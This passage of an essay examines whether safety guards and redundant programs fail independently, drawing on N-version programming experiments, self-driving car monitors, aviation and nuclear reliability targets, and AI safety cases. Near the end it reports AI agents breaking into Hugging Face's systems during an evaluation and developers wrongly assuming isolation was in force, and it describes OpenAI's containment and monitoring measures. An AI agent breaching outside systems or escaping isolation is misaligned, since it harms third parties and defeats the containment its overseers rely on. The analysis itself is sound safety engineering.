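A good guard would make a weak prior for the policy matter less, because an accident would then require the policy and the guard to fail on the same occasion. Engineers routinely assume that hardware components fail independently, which Butler and Finelli find reasonable for components with separate housings, power supplies and shielding. But design faults come from human reasoning, so two designs can share a fault even if the people who made them never met.

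### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence concerned N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate, conjectured that separate teams' errors would seldom coincide. If he was right, engineers could build an extremely reliable system out of ordinary programs.

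In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. As they later explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, 27 students at two universities worked from the same requirements, each writing and testing a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. After an acceptance check on 200 typical inputs, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million inputs from an operational profile that people at Boeing considered realistic.

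The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the average probability of failure was 0.0007 per input. If three such programs failed independently, the probability that at least two failed on the same input would be

$$3p^2-2p^3\approx1.5\times10^{-6}.$$

The actual average for groups of three was $4\times10^{-5}$, more than 20 times as high as independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

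Many of the faults that made the students' programs fail on the same inputs looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they realised that the faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for those inputs.

Avizienis and his former students blamed the experiment's methods. They called the programming casual, the acceptance check too small and the six-page specification too short to allow much diversity. They also cited their own later study of six programs written in six languages, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

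Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 inputs only screened programs the students had already tested, and that nobody had shown that more testing would remove shared faults. All the joint failures involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart, so copying was an unlikely explanation. They had kept their specification short to avoid advising students on how to write the program, whereas the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and fixed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. Counting identical faults can't settle whether programs fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input.

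A later study supported them. David Eckhardt of NASA led the group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent, as it reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The average failure probability was 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for groups of three. If failures were independent, the figure for groups of three would be about 0.0001, so joint failures were about twice as common as predicted. In the first experiment, they were more than 20 times as common as predicted. The excess varies so much that an assessor can't measure it in one project and use it to correct the figures for another.

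### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let $\theta(s)$ be the share of them that fail on input $s$. Two teams that work separately amount to two random draws from this collection. On a given input, their programs both fail with probability $\theta(s)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

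$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The probability that the guard and the policy both fail on an input is the probability predicted by independence plus a second term. That term is zero only if every input is equally hard, so developing the two separately isn't enough to make their failures independent.

A small difference in difficulty between inputs can make programs much more likely to fail together. Knight and Leveson's averages would result if about 3.6% of inputs were hard and each program failed on about 1.9% of those and none of the rest. Most programs would handle any given hard input correctly. But if one program failed, the chance that another also failed on the same input would rise from 0.07% to 1.9%.

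An input can be hard because the task is hard or because of what the programmers have in common. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) mentions shared training, programming languages and reference materials, and gaps and ambiguities in the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds common design strategies and similar reasoning, and describes a way to test whether programs written by language models fail together. Two neural networks trained on the same data have even more in common than two students who took the same course.

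Using different methods can help if different inputs are hard for each. In the earlier example, the same 1% of inputs were hard for both systems, and they failed together with probability $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the probability under independence. If only a tenth of each system's hard inputs were also hard for the other, the probability would be $10^{-5}$, and if none were, the two systems would never fail together. Diverse systems can therefore fail together less often than independent ones, but an assessor has to know how much their hard inputs overlap.

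### How much testing independence would take

Butler and Finelli show why tests can't establish independence when failure rates are very low. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in $10^{10}$ hours. If they actually failed together once in $10^7$ hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of ending without a joint failure. An assessor who took that result as proof of independence would claim a joint failure rate 1,000 times too low.

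Showing that the guard and the policy fail together no more often than the required rate takes as much testing as showing directly that the whole system meets that rate. Experiments with less reliable programs can disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but finding independent failures in those programs wouldn't show that extremely reliable ones also fail independently.

The same problem arises with a guard. If a policy creates a hazard once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses 1% of these hazards, there is an accident once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that the guard misses no more than 1% takes 300 hazards without a miss. Waiting for the policy to create 300 hazards takes 300,000 hours, the same amount of accident-free driving needed to demonstrate the accident rate directly.

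Engineers can save time by staging the 300 hazards, but they must then assume that the guard does equally well against the hazards the policy creates. Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel result avoids this assumption by using the probability that the guard has no dangerous faults. Few engineers would claim that a guard that relies on learned perception has no such faults.

### Guards that need learned perception

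A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor data into a world model, a continually updated record of the road layout and the objects on the road. The policy uses this model to plan its actions, and a guard can use the same model to check them. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the model shows empty road where she is standing. The policy may then plan to drive through that spot, and the guard would approve the plan even if its calculation had been proved correct.

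Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection to two existing proposals because both use the main system's world model. The AI Safety Force Field is meant to keep a car out of unsafe situations, and REDriver checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) instead uses a learned monitor to predict how risky a component's output is. The monitor receives the same inputs as the component, so bad sensor data could mislead both.

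*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between hazards that a car's perception system overlooks and hazards that it detects but the driving policy responds to badly. A guard that shares the policy's perception can help only in the second case. If perception failures caused 70% of an unguarded car's accidents, such a guard could prevent at most the other 30%.

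In Popov and colleagues' model of fast driving between intersections, an overlooked hazard goes undetected for 0.8 seconds on average before the car either detects it or crashes. At 15 m/s, the car travels 12 m in that time, nearly half of the 26 m it needed to stop in the earlier braking example. A guard that overlooked the hazard for just as long would also start braking 12 m later.

### What the remedies buy

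Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of arranging perception, policy and guards. They call a system assured if engineers can justify strong confidence in its safety by conventional methods:

| Arrangement | Assessment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard uses the policy's world model | Unassured | Both miss the same object |
| Guard has its own learned perception and world model | Unassured | Either model could be the wrong one |
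| Diverse perception systems build one shared model | Weakly assured | Some scenes are hard for all of them |
| Simple backup guard without machine learning | Assured | Crude interventions and limited coverage |
| Learned perception with an action guard, plus the simple backup | Assured | Still depends on the backup's coverage |
| Several simple backups, each for narrow conditions | Assured | The system must recognise the conditions correctly |

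Separate perception, the second row, doesn't solve the problem because when the two models disagree, the system can't tell which is right. It could brake whenever either model shows an obstacle, but then it would brake for the false alarms of both. The guard could use a simpler model that puts a safety box around every object without identifying it, but Bloomfield and Rushby don't think current methods could provide credible assurance for it.

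They prefer to combine diverse sensors and perception systems in one model that predicts what the sensors should detect next. If a tracked car suddenly disappears, the prediction is wrong. A slower reasoning process can then infer that an undetected vehicle is blocking the view, add it to the model and change lanes as a precaution.

This method can miss an error that affects both prediction and detection. A system that can't see white trucks against clouds will predict an empty road, detect an empty road and find no error until it hits a truck. Adding a different kind of sensor reduces the risk because it might detect the truck. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that there will always be more hard cases, however many developers collect. They doubt that any training set included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels by another vehicle, as happened in the Cruise accident.

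Layered guards mainly reduce how often the crude backup has to act. If the policy creates a hazard every 100 hours and an intermediate guard resolves 95% of them, the backup acts about once in 2,000 hours. By the rule of three, about 60 hazards without a miss would support the 95% figure, so this claim takes little testing. The safety claim still depends on the backup, and the few hazards that reach it may be unusually difficult.

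An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is meant for, and Bloomfield and Rushby call a narrow set of such conditions a micro-ODD. Limiting each backup to a micro-ODD makes its task easier, which should mean fewer false alarms and gentler interventions. But every backup then depends on the component that selects among them. If that component selects the short-range guard meant for slow traffic when the car is on a motorway, the guard may work as designed and still brake too late. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the conditions may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

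### How the policy changes the guard's task

Even a guard with its own sensors isn't independent of the policy, because the policy's behaviour determines which hazards the guard meets. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove the car, and a separate safety monitor could trigger emergency braking. The monitor used lidar, a laser sensor that the network did not use.

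They saved the network at several stages of training and tested each version in the same scenarios. The car drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. This measured the monitor's coverage, the share of the policy's crashes that it prevents.

Some improvements to the policy reduced the monitor's coverage. Terrosi and colleagues also found that further training could make the policy safer by itself but the guarded car less safe. This example, with invented numbers, shows how. The guard stops every easy hazard and no hard ones, and the counts are for a million kilometres:

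| Policy | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Crashes without guard | Guard's coverage | Crashes with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| First retraining | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Second retraining | 10 | 20 | 30 | 33% | 20 |

The first retraining removes 80% of the policy's crashes, but the guard was already stopping all of those, so the guarded car crashes as often as before. With the second, the policy alone is still much safer than the original, but the guarded car crashes twice as often as it did before retraining. An assessor who assumed that the guard's coverage had stayed at 90% would expect three crashes with the guard, but there are 20.

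The experiment used a primitive simulated car and a network at an early stage of training, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often. It also left out crashes caused by the guard. For example, a policy might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the guard brake hard when another car is close behind. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers can't multiply an old coverage figure by the new policy's hazard rate and have to test the new policy and the guard together.

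### Whether the guard is in force

For an AI agent that works through software tools, the guard may be isolation, which restricts the agent to systems its developers have chosen. In incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and August 2026, the developers had wrongly assumed that isolation was in force. A guarantee based on a system's architecture therefore also needs evidence that the installed system matches that architecture.

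Even a flawless barrier gives no protection where it is missing. If one installation in 100 lacks its barrier, and the agent would take a dangerous action in one of every 1,000 episodes without it, the average probability of failure is at least $10^{-5}$ per episode, however good the barrier is elsewhere. Developers can reduce this risk by checking that each installation has a working barrier before use and after every change. They also need to monitor the barrier during operation, because someone could change a setting after the check.

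### What an imperfect guard is worth

Accepting all of these findings does not rule out using a guard. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed about 17 times less often than single programs, even though their failures were not independent. In the NASA study, groups of three failed 30 times less often. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Les Hatton, who argued that several versions can be worthwhile even if their failures are not independent. The programs in both studies failed often enough for researchers to measure the gain, which might be smaller for more reliable programs. Knight and Leveson objected only to relying on several versions for extremely high reliability, not to using them at all.

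Defenders also point out that a simple guard rests on fewer assumptions than a learned policy and that engineers can test each assumption separately. They can place 3,000 obstacles in front of a sensor, measure the brakes on a wet road and calculate the longest time a check could take. If the sensor detected every obstacle, the test would limit the probability of a miss to 0.1% for obstacles of that kind. There is no comparable list of assumptions for the policy, whose mistakes could arise from almost any feature of a scene.

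Where engineers have proved that the guard works, retraining the policy can't weaken it. In the invented example, the guard stops every easy hazard with all three policies. Only the number of hard hazards affects the number of crashes, so an assessor could concentrate on those after each update. But showing that a new policy creates no more than one hard hazard in a million kilometres would still take three million kilometres of driving without one.

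## How low a risk must be shown, and who bears it in the meantime?

One hard hazard in a million kilometres might be acceptable for a delivery robot but not for a school bus. The amount of testing required always depends on the highest hazard rate considered acceptable, and people who disagree about whether a failure-free record is good enough often have different rates in mind.

### Where one in a billion comes from

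Civil aviation's figure of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from America's Federal Aviation Administration, explains how British regulators arrived at it. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems. Concorde's systems could therefore cause one severe accident in $10^7$ hours. Checking this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning ways in which its systems could cause a disaster, and gave each an equal share:

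$$\frac{10^{-6}\times0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\text{ per hour}.$$

The wording of the rule leads to about the same number. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at $10^8$ to $10^9$ flights of about 90 minutes. At $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the expected number of failures is between 0.15 and 1.5, so a type near the upper end of that range would probably have at least one.

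In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given critical system over 30 years. This is consistent with each aircraft flying ten hours a day, or $1.1\times10^8$ hours across the fleet. If each aircraft had 100 such systems that only just met the limit, the fleet would be expected to have about 11 catastrophic failures in that time. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed with them, and with other safeguards, have proved acceptably safe.

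Human driving causes $2.7\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. That is 270 times $10^{-9}$, but $10^{-9}$ is the allowance for only one of an aircraft's 100 failure conditions. The allowance for all 100 together is $10^{-7}$, less than three times stricter than the human driving rate, though a single airliner accident can kill hundreds of people. Requiring $10^{-9}$ of a whole learned policy is therefore a hundred times stricter than what regulators required of all Concorde's systems combined.

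The aviation limits also depend on how bad the failure is. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers may occur up to about once in $10^7$ hours. A failure that might only injure people may occur up to about once in $10^5$ hours. Most fatal car crashes would belong in the first group.

### Targets in other industries

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini compared the reliability targets for two nuclear reactors. The protection system of Sizewell B needed a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-7}$, while the proposed UK EPR, a newer design, required $10^{-9}$. If an emergency arose once a year, that would mean one failure in 10 million years and one in a billion years. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that the requirements had become stricter while methods of checking them had not kept up.

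A target for a whole system need not apply to each part. Sizewell B's protection software had to achieve only $10^{-3}$, which left $10^{-4}$ for the hard-wired backup to achieve if the two failed independently.

Supporting the UK EPR's target at 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free demands. One processor core could run them in 108 days at 320 tests a second, the speed of the British test set-up that Ashmore described. But the 1% doubt about a simulator in the earlier example would still keep the expected failure probability at or above $10^{-6}$, a thousand times the target.

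The 1993 paper lists an even stricter requirement, for a processor on urban trains that must fail less than once in $10^{12}$ hours. Robotic surgery is at the other extreme, because human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients. A robot could also operate where a human surgeon can't. Supporters of early deployment make a similar argument about driving.

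### How much safer than human drivers?

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how many lives society would lose by holding back imperfect driverless cars. They compare two policies:

| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
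| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the case where self-driving cars are introduced early, they improve with experience and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives than waiting in all of them in the long run and in most of them in the short run.

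Very little of this benefit comes from the initial 10% improvement in safety. If cars with only that improvement drove 1% of America's miles, they would save about 33 lives a year. The large savings depend on the cars becoming much safer and on people starting to buy them 20 years sooner. If wide use hardly speeds up the improvement, a company could develop the policy with a small fleet and expand once it was much safer, without waiting until 2040.

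The model also assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale, but Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given safety threshold. By the formula behind the earlier RAND figures, a fleet with 10% fewer deaths per mile would have to drive about 51 billion miles, or about 245 years at Waymo's current pace, to give an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. A much safer fleet would need far fewer miles. The lenient policy would therefore release cars whose advantage nobody could confirm from their mileage, and regulators would have to rely on other evidence.

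"No worse than now" can also be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm system that might miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Its effect on safety would also depend on its displays and on how well the operators were trained. Similarly, a driving policy might cause fewer crashes but more serious ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for a much stricter target because of how the public is likely to react. They say there is wide agreement that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who called ten times safer "nowhere near good enough". Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. In the United States, a tenfold improvement would leave about 3,500 deaths a year, and a hundredfold improvement would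 leave 350.

They equate one death per billion miles with $4\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour at 25 miles an hour, but the correct figure is $2.5\times10^{-8}$. They are still right that such targets are in the range of aviation's. A hundredfold improvement on human drivers means about $2.7\times10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, and a thousandfold improvement means about $2.7\times10^{-10}$.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of public reaction is Cruise, which lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They add that the company's poor initial response probably made the penalty harsher.

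Waymo's experience suggests otherwise, since passengers have kept using its cars even though its 82% reduction in injury crashes falls far short of a hundredfold improvement and its record includes a death and several recalls. However, at the RAND death rate, a fleet of Waymo's size would have only about two deaths a year even if it were no safer than human drivers, so nobody yet knows how the public would respond to hundreds a year.

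Kalra accepts that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thinks the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The two sides therefore disagree partly about a factual question, how many deaths people will tolerate from a machine that is safer than they are. But the answer wouldn't settle what the target ought to be, because a hundredfold target might avoid a backlash and still lead to avoidable deaths if it kept cars with a tenfold improvement off the roads for years.

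Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and says it did not influence the research, which was peer reviewed.

### What rules and standards accept as evidence

A clean record alone does not satisfy the FAA. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Because nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, FAA guidance allows manufacturers to use disciplined development processes to limit design errors. Service experience on other aircraft can help to show that equipment works properly, but the manufacturer must show that that experience is relevant to the new installation.

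IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, comes closest to accepting a clean record. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are grades of required reliability. Its Annex D gives the failure-free operation needed to claim each level for existing software, an approach that engineers call "proven in use". Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table, and these are the figures for 95% confidence:

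| Level | Allowed probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Allowed dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 300 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 300,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion |

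A policy with 1,000 failure-free episodes would qualify for SIL 1. The upper bound on its failure rate, 0.3%, is within the range for SIL 2, but Annex D requires enough evidence to support the lowest failure rate in each range.

Critics say the calculation is easier than justifying its assumptions. Ladkin describes a client who has about $10^8$ failure-free hours from an operating system and wants to use it in a SIL 3 application. Ladkin objects that those hours count as evidence only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. He treats everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down, including the timing, as one input, and a sequence that long is unlikely ever to recur. He therefore doubts anyone could show that the distributions match.

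This goes too far, because the mathematics requires past and future runs to come from the same distribution, not the same sequences to recur. A pollster can learn about an election from 1,000 voters without meeting those voters again. But Ladkin is right that the client must show that the conditions match, which can be difficult. In one of his examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

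The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers this condition and the need for unchanged software so strict that Annex D is "all but inapplicable in most cases for software". In principle, a clean record could be enough under Annex D, but the client would need separate evidence that these conditions hold. Daniels and Tudor nevertheless report industry pressure to accept software for safety-critical use because of its service history. An aviation standards committee is working on guidance.

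Under the standards written for automated vehicles, a failure-free test record would be only one piece of evidence. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) and monitoring in service to check that its claims remain true. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from 2024 for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers safety requirements, training data, testing and the argument that connects them.

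Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A company must also show that the vehicle can drive legally, and it remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. A clean crash record would help but wouldn't be enough, since a car can break traffic law many times without crashing.

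American federal law has traditionally required no proof of a vehicle's driving ability before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The regulator can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A company can therefore start without a clean record, and can still face a recall despite having one if a dangerous defect appears later. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits for testing and for carrying passengers.

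### Safety cases for AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deployment. For the most capable AI models, deployment may be too late to start making that argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any public release.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes three parts: alignment training, which includes not rewarding a model for cheating; containment, which keeps the model inside isolated systems; and live monitoring, which can pause a training run automatically. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which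 developers must stop.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines did not cover the use of models by employees or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has now introduced safety cases. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model at each stage, so a clean record for the model alone would not be enough.

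Such a safety case still needs a definition of acceptable risk. Regulators could derive aviation's target from a known accident rate and a list of ways an aircraft could fail. AI developers have neither a long accident record nor anything close to a complete list of what an agent might do wrong.

### Who carries the risk while evidence accumulates

A fleet that collects its evidence in service exposes the public to the risk that the evidence is meant to measure. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate $p$ takes $3/p$ miles without a failure. If the fleet's true rate is $\lambda$, the expected number of failures over that distance is $3\lambda/p$. A fleet that exactly meets its target would therefore be expected to have three failures over that distance. A fleet with ten times the target rate would be expected to have 30, although regulators would probably stop it long before then.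 A stricter target also takes longer to demonstrate, so it protects the public only if much of the evidence comes from something other than driving in service.

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and benefit from it, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with it whether they agree or not. The FAA partly recognises this problem in aviation by telling aircraft manufacturers to consider risks to ground crew as well as to people on board.

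A comparison of total deaths can hide an increase in risk for people who never agreed to it. Suppose human-driven cars in a city kill 70 occupants and 30 pedestrians over some period, and a learned policy would kill 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrians are a third more likely to die. A regulator who wanted to protect pedestrians could require the policy to be at least as safe as human drivers for each group. Showing this would take more evidence, because each group has fewer deaths to count.

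People outside the company have even less say over the training of an AI model. They may not know that a training run is happening, and the developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Littlewood and Strigini see three options when nobody can show that a system meets its target before it enters service. Society can deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a less demanding target, at least for the system's early life. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Engineers can say how much confidence the evidence supports, but they shouldn't overstate that confidence to make the decision look purely technical. An honest calculation may show little reason for confidence before deployment, which Littlewood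 and Strigini count as an advantage of using probabilities.

That decision includes the size of the first deployment, which is the reason for the staged approach that Bishop and his colleagues call bootstrapping. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a driving policy is as safe as human drivers, but sees a 10% chance that it is ten times as dangerous. If the fleet drives 10 million miles in its first year, this doubt adds about 0.1 to the expected number of deaths. If the policy drove all 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, the same doubt would add about 29,000. Residents of the first city would still bear the early risk for everyone who benefits later, so a city council could reasonably ask for compensation, public crash data or the power to stop the trial.
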